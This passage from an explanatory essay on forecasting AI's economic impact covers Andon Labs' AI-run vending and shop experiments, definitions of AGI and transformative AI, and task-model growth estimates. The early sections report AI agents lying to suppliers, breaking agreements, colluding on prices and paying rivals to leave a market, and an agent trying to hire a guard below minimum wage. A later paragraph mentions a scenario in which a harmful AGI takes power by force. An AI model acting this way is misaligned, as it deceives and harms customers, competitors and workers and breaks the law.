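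Andon Labs also runs a version in which agents compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August that three AI models ran rival machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email each other under pseudonyms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), it broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers along the way.

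If the agents started with the usual $500, the winner multiplied its money more than twentyfold, a better return than Suleyman's test requires. But it had a full simulated year, and multiplying $500 by selling snacks is much easier than multiplying $100,000. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 in a year in the version without AI rivals, so agents could still do much better there too.

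Earlier models behaved similarly. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* describes a simulation in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 paid competitors to leave a market and then raised its prices. Claude Opus 4.6 sold KitKats at a 75% markup to a rival that urgently needed stock. Schemes like these can raise an agent's profit while making its customers and competitors worse off, so a high score is a poor measure of how much the agent has added to the economy.

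The best reply is that Suleyman designed the test to warn people about what AI can do, and he didn't assume that the AI would behave well. He writes that systems able to pass could also win elections, hack rivals and seize territory. An AI that made $1 million by deceiving people would have shown the kind of ability he wanted to detect. I think this reply works as a defence of the test as a warning. It doesn't show that the test measures economic benefit, for which an evaluator would at least need to audit the accounts and disqualify illegal or dishonest profits.

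### Real shops

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, named Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack, while people from Andon Labs restocked the refrigerator and acted as its wholesaler.

The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up almost all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced a plan to end discount codes, but went back to offering them within days.

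The second phase went better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius's operators moved it to newer models and gave it a web browser, software for tracking customers and a display of what each item had cost. They also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which was among the changes that helped most. By the end of this phase, it had few loss-making weeks and had expanded to New York and London.

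Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, which may have done more harm than good. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Anthropic noted that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model.

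People were still doing more than Suleyman's rules would seem to allow. They delivered goods and corrected bad decisions by the agents that someone who merely signed whatever the AI produced would have let through. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

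The sums were also small. In one message, Seymour Cash gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, of which the business had made $2,649.

### A shop with $100,000

In 2026 Andon Labs ran an experiment closer in size to Suleyman's test. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna a corporate credit card. SFist (2026) reports that Luna had to open the shop for less than $100,000 and turn a profit, although Andon Labs' founders did not expect it to make much money. Luna, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, got the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff.

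Luna had hired two full-time workers. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs formally employed them and guaranteed their pay so that nobody's livelihood would depend on the AI's judgment alone. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone first had to remind Luna of the policy it had written.

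After five months, $60,000 of the $100,000 was left. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop otherwise empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. The shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. One clerk told another publication that he almost felt he was running the shop himself while an AI kept a checklist, though he also called Luna a "decent manager".

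This is only weak evidence about how an AI would do on the test itself. A physical shop must pay rent and staff, which an online seller can largely avoid. But an AI-run shop also attracts attention that an ordinary one would not. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written after 13 days, the shop's AI conceded that some customers came out of curiosity and that their curiosity could not sustain a three-year lease.

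Andon Labs has also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) says that Mona received a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. The café's sales, before costs, came to 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $5,000), according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*.

No AI system is publicly known to have passed the modern Turing test as Suleyman stated it, so his two-year forecast was too early. The two-to-five-year range for ACI has not yet ended. More attempts are likely, because in September 2026 Andon Labs released a preview of Pion, a platform that lets other people have AI agents run a business.

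A person working with AI may well reach $1 million before an AI does so alone. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) describes entrepreneurs who use teams of agents instead of employees for jobs such as answering sales emails and monitoring finances. These businesses would not pass the test if their founders still made the main decisions. But if enough people could run a company this way, AI might change the economy greatly before any agent could run one alone.

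## How does transformative AI differ from AGI for a forecaster?

Either AGI or transformative AI could exist without the other. An estimate of when AGI will arrive is therefore only part of a forecast of when AI will transform the world.

### Why one can come without the other

Employers would have little use for an AGI that cost more than the people it could replace. A much cheaper system might still have little effect if there weren't enough chips to run many copies of it. Suppose the world's chips could run 20 million copies, each as productive per hour as an average worker. Working around the clock, or about four times normal hours, they would do the work of 80 million people, only about 2% of the world's workforce of roughly 3.6 billion. Laws could also keep an AGI out of most workplaces, or its owner might reserve it for military use.

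Conversely, AI could start a new industrial revolution without being AGI, if it were far better than people in a few decisive fields, such as designing batteries and power stations, but poor at much else. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, thought that many specialised models might transform the economy together before any one model could do so alone (interview with Filan, 2021, *Forecasting Transformative AI*). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that human-level machine intelligence has to outperform people at every task, whereas transformative AI could complement them at some.

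Karnofsky thought AGI would probably be enough for a transformation but not necessary. If so, transformative AI should be at least about as likely as AGI by any given date, and he could use forecasts of human-level AI as evidence about it. In 2016 he cited a survey that asked AI researchers when they expected high-level machine intelligence, but he gave it little weight, mainly because he suspected that they had answered off the cuff.

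A forecast of AGI by a given year can also serve as a forecast of transformative AI if "transformative" describes what AI can do. Karnofsky made his predictions using his detailed definition, which a system can meet just by being able to do most jobs at a competitive price. The forecasts are not interchangeable if the definition requires actual effects. If AGI arrives in 2039 and takes ten years to transform the economy, a forecast of AGI by 2040 would be correct, but the transformation would not be complete until 2049.

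### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI vary almost as much as definitions of transformative AI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), a team mostly from Google DeepMind, compared nine definitions of AGI in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* and proposed six principles for a better one. One principle is to judge a system by its potential and not by its deployment, so a system that has shown it can do the required tasks well enough is an AGI even if nobody uses it. They argue that requiring deployment would introduce legal, social and ethical obstacles unrelated to the technology.

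The rule makes AGI easier to forecast because it leaves out everything that happens after a successful demonstration, but a forecaster still has to know how good the system must be. Morris and colleagues grade general systems by comparing them with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th. The level above these, superintelligence, outperforms everyone. None of the levels requires physical skills.

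"Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT as "Emerging" as of September 2023, one level below "Competent". The paper suggests that Competent best matches most earlier definitions of AGI, but that OpenAI's definition is closer to "Exceptional", a higher level. Two people who both predict AGI by 2035 could therefore have quite different systems in mind.

METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that tests AI systems, adds other definitions, including some that depend on economic effects. The table below combines examples from both sources.

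| Who proposed or used it | AGI is AI that... | Could a laboratory check it before release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Gubrud, 1997 | Rivals the brain in complexity and speed, and can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation | Mostly |
| Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel | Can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | Yes |
| Murray Shanahan | Can learn as broad a range of tasks as a person can | Yes |
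| Gary Marcus | Is flexible and general, and as resourceful and reliable as a person | Yes |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig | Has broad generality, which they thought the best chatbots of 2023 already had | Yes |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Probably |
| METR | Automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects lasting months | Depends on what "automates" means |
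| Microsoft and OpenAI, according to a news report | Generates $100 billion in profit | No |
| Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft | Brings 10% economic growth | No |

OpenAI's charter is a borderline case. Morris and colleagues liked that economic value is measurable but worried that a system produces it only once someone deploys it. METR's wording is similarly ambiguous, since "automates" could mean that AI can do the work or that it is already doing it.

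The last two definitions clearly depend on effects, which differ greatly in size. A profit of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output, and a few of the largest companies already earn about that much. A company could reach it by selling a popular product that was nowhere near AGI, or could build an AGI, give it away and never reach it.

Growth of 10% would be a much bigger event, about twice the growth rate of the 1950 to 1973 boom and higher than the 5% to 8% growth in output per worker implied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues' threshold for transformative AI. By those two standards, AGI would be a larger economic change than transformative AI. Growiec and Prettner's definition of transformative AI, however, depends only on ability. A forecaster has to read the definition of each term to know whether it concerns ability or effects.

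*Concepts in advanced AI governance* suggests that definitions based on AI's form suit researchers trying to build it, while definitions based on its effects on society suit people studying those effects.

### What each forecaster has to estimate

A person forecasting AGI has to estimate when a system will pass an agreed set of tests. In a well-known example on the forecasting website Metaculus, Barnett (2020) asked *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The prediction market Manifold has copied the question and its rules in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which requires a single software system to meet several criteria, including passing a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio. A laboratory could run such a test without selling the system to anyone.

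A person forecasting the effects of AI has to estimate that date and several other things:

- How much will the system cost to run, compared with the people who now do the work?
- Will there be enough chips to run it on a large scale? Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of an AI that can do half of all cognitive tasks when there is only enough computing power for one copy. It could not replace the people doing those tasks.
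- Will governments allow people to use it, and will its developers want to sell it?
- How quickly will it spread? Davidson counts AI as "readily" able to do a task only if organisations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year.
- Which bottlenecks will remain? In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold if the stock of physical capital and the level of technology stayed the same. A house still needs materials, however clever its architect is.
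- How fast would the economy have grown without AI?

The last estimate is easy to overlook. Suppose world growth stays at 3%, but without AI an ageing workforce would have reduced it to 1%. AI has then tripled growth relative to what it would have been, although the measured rate hasn't changed. Growth can also rise sharply without AI. If a war destroys a third of the world's output and the economy regains all of it in one year, growth that year is 50%. Davidson therefore says that growth from recovery after a war or disaster shouldn't count as a sign of AI's impact.

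He thinks the speed of AI's impact is probably more important than the speed at which its abilities improve, but harder to forecast because more factors influence it.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the two forecasts combine. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AGI will arrive by a certain date. If it does, she thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will also have transformed the economy by that date. If it doesn't, she thinks there is a 5% chance that less general AI will have done so. The total probability of a transformation by that date is:

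0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.14 + 0.015 = 0.155, or 15.5%

She can consistently believe that AGI will probably arrive in time but that the transformation probably won't. About 90% of her total probability of transformation (0.14 out of 0.155) comes from the case in which AGI arrives, even though a transformation does not strictly require AGI.

The next table changes one estimate at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

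| Estimate that changes | Range | Chance of transformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI by the date | 50% to 90% | 12.5% to 18.5% |
| Transformation by the date, given AGI | 5% to 60% | 5% to 43.5% |
| Transformation by the date, without AGI | 1% to 15% | 14.3% to 18.5% |

The forecast depends most on the chance of transformation given AGI. Even if the forecaster became certain that AGI would arrive in time, her probability of transformative AI would rise only to 20%. She would learn more by studying costs, chip supply and bottlenecks than by refining her forecast of AGI.

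That advice depends on the numbers she started with. Suppose she expected AGI to transform the economy quickly and put the chance of transformation given AGI at 90%. Her total would then be 64.5%, and each extra 10 percentage points on the chance of AGI would add 8.5 points to the total, compared with only 1.5 in the original example. A forecaster can treat the two forecasts as nearly the same only if she expects transformation to follow AGI quickly.

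A forecaster might reach the 20% by combining several estimates. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AGI is cheap enough, and that there are enough chips, to run it widely. If so, there is a 60% chance that laws and businesses allow it to spread in time. If they do, there is a 50% chance that no bottleneck keeps growth below the threshold. Multiplying these probabilities gives 21%.

The forecaster has to estimate the probability of each condition assuming that the earlier ones have been met. If she estimates each in isolation, her final answer may be too low, because meeting one condition can make the next more likely. Very cheap AI, for instance, would give businesses more reason to adopt it and governments more reason to permit it.

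The chance of transformation by the deadline also depends on when AGI arrives, not just whether it arrives in time. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in the first or second half of the forecast period. If the chance of transformation is 30% after an early arrival and 10% after a late one, because less time remains, the average is 20%. If new evidence showed that any AGI within the period would arrive in the first half, the total chance of transformation would rise from 15.5% to 22.5%, although the chance of AGI by the deadline would still be 70%.

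Forecasters also expect transformative AI to arrive later than AGI. In October 2025, the median forecast for Barnett's AGI question was October 2033. A month later, the median for a question by Aldred and Barnett (2023), *When will we have transformative AI?*, was September 2043, about ten years after the AGI date.

Metaculus users have also directly forecast how long before or after AGI the world economy would first be 25% larger than in every previous year. Their median was 3.4 years after AGI, with a range from 1.6 years before to 13.7 years after. Different groups answered these questions, so the forecasts need not be consistent with each other. But the range begins before AGI, which suggests that some forecasters take seriously the possibility of extreme growth without it.

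### The date in a forecast

"Transformative AI by 2040" could refer to several dates. Suppose a laboratory trains a system in 2033 that could transform the economy. By 2037, so many businesses and governments depend on it that nobody could realistically stop the change. In 2046, statistics show that growth has passed the agreed threshold. The forecast was right if it referred to when a capable system existed or when the change became practically unstoppable, but wrong if it referred to when growth figures confirmed the change.

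The date when a capable system first exists matters most for safety, because serious misuse or loss of control could become possible then. But this date can be hard to identify, since the laboratory may keep the system secret or may not realise what it can do until people have used it for a year.

Muehlhauser meant the date when the effects become more or less locked in. This date is useful to a grantmaker, since money intended to influence the outcome has to arrive before then. But no test can show that an outcome has become unavoidable, so historians could still be arguing about the date long after the transformation. The date could even come before a capable system exists, if governments and companies had committed so much money to building one that somebody was bound to succeed.

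Growth statistics are the clearest evidence of whether AI has become transformative, but also the latest to arrive. Davidson warns that economic signs of AI may appear only long after dangerous abilities do. Measuring growth adds a further delay, because nobody can calculate a full year's growth until the year is over.

The gap between ability and effect could be long or short. Regulations and safety concerns might hold AI back and then ease over several decades, so that a sudden jump in ability had a gradual effect. More advanced systems might also need less adaptation by businesses and spread faster than earlier ones, so the economic effects could catch up with the technology. In Davidson's most extreme example, regulations prevent AI from having almost any economic impact until an AGI with harmful goals suddenly takes power by force, and a forecaster watching growth figures would get no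 warning.

The expected date of transformative AI affected what kind of work Open Philanthropy would fund. Cotra told Filan that the most important question was whether transformative AI within 10 to 20 years was plausible, with a probability in the tens of percent. If so, funders could make fairly specific plans, because they might already know which institutions would build the systems and roughly how the systems would work. If it were 40 to 80 years away, Cotra thought slower and broader work, such as outreach to high-school students, would become more attractive. Both plans depend mainly on when capable systems will exist, so a funder would first need to convert a forecast of when GDP growth reaches a threshold into an estimate of when those systems will exist.

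### "Capable of" and "precipitates"

Karnofsky's two definitions contain the same ambiguity. His rough definition requires AI that "precipitates" a historic transition, while his labour test requires only that AI be "capable of" the work.

Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, used a definition that falls between the two. It defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, "assuming that it is used everywhere that it would be economically profitable", as quoted in a Metaculus question by the user nostramus.

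The figure of ten comes from the industrial revolution. By Cotra's rough estimates, world economic growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. Maddison's figures for slightly different periods give a rise of more than sixfold. With recent growth at 2% to 3%, a tenfold increase means 20% to 30% a year. If someone developed transformative AI and people used it wherever it was profitable, the world economy would more than double within four years.

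The assumption about profitable use lets a forecaster ignore regulation, secrecy and the slowness of businesses to adopt new tools. The forecaster still has to account for cost, since using an expensive system would often be unprofitable, and for bottlenecks, since the definition requires rapid growth and not merely widespread use.

In the worked example, the forecaster gave a 60% chance that laws and businesses would let AGI spread in time. Under Cotra's definition, she can leave that estimate out, which raises the chance of transformation given AGI from about 20% to 35%. If nothing else changes, her total rises from 15.5% to 26%, even though she has no new evidence about AI.

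The disadvantage of defining AI by the growth it could cause is that nobody may ever observe that growth. Cotra said so in a 2022 interview with Docker, *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. For example, the developers of a transformative system might use it to gain a military advantage instead of selling it. The system would still meet her definition, but the only evidence would be an estimate of what it could have done in a free market. Economists would probably disagree about that estimate, much as they disagree about the effects of untried policies.

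To make transformative AI concrete enough to forecast, Cotra imagined training one AI model so capable that running many copies of it would transform the economy. She then estimated how much computation the training would take and when a developer could afford it. She used the human brain as a rough guide to how large the model would have to be. Her estimates of the required computation were extremely uncertain, spanning about 22 orders of magnitude.

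The report estimated about a 50% chance that this much computation would be affordable by 2050. That estimate is about the cost of training, not the arrival of transformative AI, which could come earlier if a collection of specialised models was enough, or later if developers had the computing power but lacked suitable data or training environments. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* says that, according to Cotra, the model's figures overstate the chance of transformative AI by 2030, roughly match it for 2050 and understate it for 2100. This pattern makes sense because other ingredients, such as data, are more likely to be missing early on, and people have more time to find other routes later.

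By 2022 Cotra had moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. The biggest reason was that she now thought AI might not need to learn new things as efficiently as people do. A system that was merely very good at software engineering might speed up AI research enough to lead to tenfold growth. That growth was still her threshold, but she now thought less general AI could cause it. Her new view gave no reason to change a forecast of when AI would learn as efficiently as a person.

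### Writing a question that someone can settle

"Will transformative AI arrive by 2040?" is too vague to settle, because people could agree on every fact about 2040 and still disagree on the answer. A usable question needs a threshold, a source of data, a period and a rule for revised figures. One version would be:

*In any calendar year from 2027 to 2040, will world GDP, adjusted for inflation, be at least twice its highest level in any year at least four years earlier?*

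- The threshold requires average growth of about 19% a year for four years, which is close to the lower end of Cotra's range.
- The data come from the *World Economic Outlook*, a regular report by the International Monetary Fund (IMF).
- The period ends with 2040, so the final answer would be available in 2041.
- For each year, the first April edition with an estimate of that year's growth decides the answer. Later revisions don't count.

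Comparing output with its earlier peak prevents a recovery from counting as a transformation. If a war cut world output from 100 to 60 and output then rose to 120 within four years, it would have doubled from its lowest point. But it would be only 20% above its earlier peak, so the growth would not count as a transformation.

A real question on Manifold, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, is similar to this one. Matthew Barnett and the economist Bryan Caplan have a bet on it. The answer is yes if inflation-adjusted world output in any year before 2043 exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak also rules out most recoveries from a downturn.

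The Manifold question requires only one year of extreme growth, so a brief spike would be enough. Steady growth of 20% a year would never be enough, even though ten years of it would make the world economy about six times as large. The four-year version handles both cases better, but it can't resolve as quickly.

The Manifold question accepts figures from the World Bank, the IMF, the United Nations or another highly credible institution. If one reports growth of 31% and another reports 29%, the answer would seem to be yes, although the author can exclude data that he considers unreliable. The question has no rule for revisions. If the IMF first reported growth of 31% and later revised it to 28%, traders could reasonably disagree about who had won.

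A question on the prediction market Polymarket about world growth in 2026 avoids both problems. Struct's *2026 World GDP Growth* reproduces its rules, which use the initial release of the IMF's April 2027 figure, so everyone knows in advance which figure will settle the question. However, a first estimate is more likely to be wrong than a later one, and that risk would probably be greater in an economy where products and prices were changing very quickly.

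Neither the Manifold question nor the four-year version mentions AI, so growth from any cause would count. Davidson thinks it would be reasonable to credit AI with most of a large acceleration if no other convincing cause was visible, though he names radical biotechnology as a possible alternative. A question could ask a panel of economists to decide whether AI was responsible, but this would bring back the kind of judgment the growth threshold was meant to avoid. Asking about the cause separately would be cleaner.

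Forecasts can differ even when the rules are precise. Traders on Manifold have put the chance of 30% growth before 2043 at 45%. On Metaculus, *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) puts Caplan's chance of winning at 85%, which implies about a 15% chance of that growth.

A forecaster can find out whether such a disagreement is about when AGI will arrive or about its effects by adding a conditional question, such as whether world output will double within four years of AGI. Since 2020, Metaculus has had a question of this kind, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, about whether annual growth will reach 30% within 15 years of such a system. In October 2025 its forecasters put the chance at 58%.

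## How much growth would come from automating work?

Whether human-level AI would bring growth of 30% a year depends partly on how much output rises when machines take over people's work. Economists often study this with a task model, which treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or laying a pipe. Producing anything takes a combination of tasks, and producers use labour or capital for each one, whichever is cheaper. AI counts as capital because it runs on machines that somebody owns. It raises output in the model by making some tasks cheaper.

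The gain depends heavily on the tasks that stay expensive. Free legal research would do little for a law firm's clients if their cases still had to wait for the same few barristers. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, production needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. Scarce tasks limit output when σ is below 1, but plentiful tasks can largely replace them when it is above 1.

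A single formula gives the cost of output once AI has changed the cost of some tasks:

P = (Σ ωᵢ cᵢ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

- P is the cost of producing one unit of output, which starts at 1.
- ωᵢ (omega) is the share of spending that goes to task i at the start. The shares add up to 1.
- cᵢ is the cost of task i compared with its starting cost, so it also starts at 1.
- Σ means adding up over all the tasks.
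- σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

The formula is easiest to interpret if people do all the tasks at the start and every cost is measured relative to wages. Output per worker is then 1/P.

### Half of all work for free

Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. With that value, the formula says to take the square root of each task's cost, average the results using the spending shares as weights, and square the average. Suppose AI makes tasks worth half of all spending free and leaves the cost of the rest unchanged:

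P = (0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √1)² = 0.5² = 0.25

Output now takes a quarter as much labour, so output per worker rises fourfold. One doubling comes from displaced workers moving to the tasks that AI can't do, so twice as much of that work gets done. The other comes from doing far more of the automated tasks, which are now free, for example by having AI check every contract ten times. If the displaced workers couldn't move, output would only double.

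The gain is much smaller if AI makes the same tasks cheap but not free. If their cost falls to a tenth:

P = (0.5 × √0.1 + 0.5 × √1)² ≈ 0.43

Output per worker then rises about 2.3 times. The automated tasks' share of spending falls from 50% to 24%, because people don't buy enough extra to offset the lower price. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. The parts of the economy that improve slowly take a growing share of spending, and so have more influence on how fast the whole economy can grow.

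The next table shows how many times output per worker rises for other values of σ.

| σ | Half of tasks cost a tenth as much | Half of tasks are free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |

The elasticity σ makes a modest difference when costs fall to a tenth and an enormous one when they fall to zero. The effects of very cheap AI are therefore hard to forecast, because the evidence on σ is thin. The figure of 0.5 goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

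The formula also leaves out how long the change takes. A fourfold rise in output per worker means growth of about 15% a year if it takes 10 years, but less than 5% a year if it takes 30. Growth from this source stops once the change is complete. At σ = 0.5, AI would have to make about 73% of all work free to match the fourteenfold rise in output per person since 1820.

### Three scenarios for 2030

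Korinek and colleagues apply this kind of model to the United States in their scenarios. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published the scenarios as a working paper in September 2026. Anthropic sells the technology the paper assesses, and some of the data come from how people use Claude. According to the paper, its views are the authors' own and not necessarily the company's.

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, employ 62.4% of workers, and AI directly affects only the tasks in these occupations. It affects other workers, such as builders and cooks, indirectly. Each scenario assumes how many tasks AI could affect, how often people use it for those tasks and how much it saves. The table weights tasks by their share of pay.

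| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in the cost of a task done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
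| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

A shortcut called Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten, comes close to the paper's results for productivity. It says that a small fall in the cost of a task raises total factor productivity (TFP) by the size of the fall times the task's share of spending. In the substantial scenario, labour receives 60% of income, AI does or helps with 12% of labour's tasks, and the saving is 0.45 in logarithms (the same as a 36% fall in cost). The gain is therefore:

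0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032, or about 3%

The same sum gives about 0.7% for the modest scenario and 14% for the extreme one, where the full model gives 13.4%.

GDP rises by more than TFP because AI makes capital more profitable, so businesses build more of it. By 2030, the extreme scenario has 56% more capital than an economy without AI. For the same AI capabilities, the result depends a good deal on how readily investors supply that capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in what businesses pay to rent capital leads investors to supply 3% more of it. If investors supplied only 1% more, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% higher than without AI, and average wages would be 9% lower. If they supplied as much capital as businesses wanted at the usual return, GDP would be 43% higher and wages 30% higher.

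TFP growth of 7.3% is well above the threshold that Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed for transformative AI, which is 3 to 5 times the historical average, although they require the faster growth to last. The substantial scenario doesn't reach that threshold, even though its GDP growth of 5.4% would be higher than in the best year of the 1990s dot-com boom.

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations and 34% higher in other occupations, where labour has become relatively scarce.

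Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Their starting point for mid-2026 is that AI could affect 14% of tasks and that people use it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all tasks. Reaching the modest scenario by 2030 would take roughly a threefold increase, and reaching the extreme one by then would take more than a twentyfold increase.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 through the polling company Morning Consult. The survey asked what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new occupation. They then put each person's answers into the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher by 2030, close to the substantial scenario.

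Respondents weren't asked about GDP, so the 8.6% gain isn't the public's own prediction. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3% to 19%. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half. Running a small online business with no employees is close to Suleyman's test, and 19% thought AI could already do this, while 52% thought it would be able to by 2030.

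The paper lists many omissions, which don't all bias its results in the same direction. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030, and feedback from research to AI's own abilities. Including either would probably raise growth. But the model also leaves out catastrophes, political reactions, financial crises and the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and so cause further job losses. It assumes that displaced workers who find a job in the other group immediately earn the same as everyone else there, although they would often start on lower pay.

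### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects far less growth from AI. The formula explains little of the disagreement, since he also uses a task model and a version of Hulten's theorem in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025). He multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them. In the abstract of the working-paper version, he estimates that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

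According to OODA Loop's *A new look at the economics of AI*, Acemoglu estimates that AI will be able to do only about 5% of tasks profitably in that time. Together, the two figures imply an average saving of about 13%:

0.05 × 0.132 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

This adds less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth over the decade. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his estimate of the GDP gain as 1.1% to 1.6% over the ten years. GDP gains about as much in the modest scenario, but sooner.

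Using the same shortcut, the TFP gain in the extreme scenario is about 22 times Acemoglu's. The whole difference comes from multiplying a share of tasks six times as large (30% against 5%) by a saving nearly four times as large (0.48 against 0.13, once labour's 60% share of income is included). Someone could therefore accept all of Acemoglu's economics and still expect a 14% gain by making different assumptions about what AI can do, how cheaply, and how many people will use it.

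Acemoglu used estimates available in 2024 as his inputs, and those may already be too low. Korinek and colleagues' starting values for mid-2026 imply a TFP gain of 0.25% to 0.38% so far, roughly 40% to 60% of his maximum for the whole decade. The comparison is imprecise because they assumed the savings based on trials rather than measuring them across the economy. But Acemoglu's estimate seems more useful as a forecast for the AI of 2024 than as a limit on what later systems could do.

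He is cautious because early studies of AI at work mostly covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear right answers, and he expects smaller savings on tasks that depend heavily on context. His calculation also leaves out most of the gains that might come from new kinds of work. Acemoglu doubts that anyone can yet identify them, and asked in the MIT article which applications "are really going to change how we do things". The critical essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that many other academic economists expect much larger effects.

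### When AI adds workers

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built a model in which computing power becomes a new supply of workers. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop:

1. Investors pay for computer chips and for research into better chips and software. Both increase "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software.
2. Developers use some of this compute to train AI. Above a certain level, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do, until it can do all of them.
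3. The rest of the compute runs "digital workers". The number of them on a task is the compute available for it divided by the compute that one worker's output requires.
4. People and digital workers produce output, together with buildings, machines and natural resources.
5. Some of the output pays for more chips and research, and the loop starts again.

In ordinary growth models, a country can invest to get more machines but not more workers. The economist Ben Golub, in a review for Epoch AI, identified this limit as what AI changes in the GATE model, where investment can also increase labour.

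In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do just 30% of tasks. Growth above 30%, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, requires AI to do about 50% to 70% of them. GATE uses a σ of about 0.61, which makes its tasks only slightly easier to substitute than those of Korinek and colleagues, so its high growth estimates must come mostly from other parts of the model.

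If σ is 0.61 in the task formula and the share of labour tasks that AI does for free rises from 30% to 40%, the remaining tasks hold back output less, and the economy's effective supply of labour rises by about 48%. If labour has a weight of 60% in production, output rises by about 26%. That would be 26% growth if it happened in one year, but under 5% a year if it took five. The high growth in GATE therefore depends on the share of automated tasks rising very quickly, which depends on investment.

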